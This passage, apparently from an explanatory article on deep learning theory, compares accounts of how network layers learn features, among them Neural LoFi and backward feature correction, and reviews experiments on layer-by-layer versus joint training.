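| Neural LoFi | Smooth non-linearity, with much smaller starting weights in each higher layer | One at a time from the input, for a short period |
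| Proof for the Random Hierarchy Model | Convolutional network whose shape matches an artificial hierarchy | One at a time from the input |
| Bottom-up argument from grokking | Deep network with random hidden layers; the main theorems cover two layers | Together, with the lowest hidden layer expected to learn first |
| Backward feature correction | Network that squares its sums, with artificial targets in which simpler parts count for more | Together, with later repairs to lower layers |

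Backward feature correction is closer to ordinary training in the way that matters most here, because its theorem allows all layers to change together. Its networks and targets are no more realistic than the others. Both views predict that lower layers make progress early, but they disagree about whether those layers can finish learning without help from higher layers. Measurements showing that lower layers settle first therefore do not decide between them.

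Dandi and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network on the animals and vehicles and measured how closely each layer's main directions matched those of Neural LoFi. When they trained the layers one at a time, each layer moved towards the predicted features during its turn. When they trained all layers together, these stages disappeared, so the strict sequence came from the training procedure, at least in this network. Joint training also needed less data and fewer steps than layer-by-layer training to overtake Neural LoFi. Dandi and colleagues name backward feature correction as one of the additions that would bring their theory closer to trained networks.

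Ma and colleagues found that training deep networks such as ResNet layer by layer severely reduces their accuracy, which also suggests that the upper layers help correct the lower ones during joint training. But Raghu and colleagues' Freeze Training, which fixes the lower layers partway through joint training, did not seem to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. The upper layers may have corrected the lower ones before each freeze, but later corrections cannot have been essential for that task.
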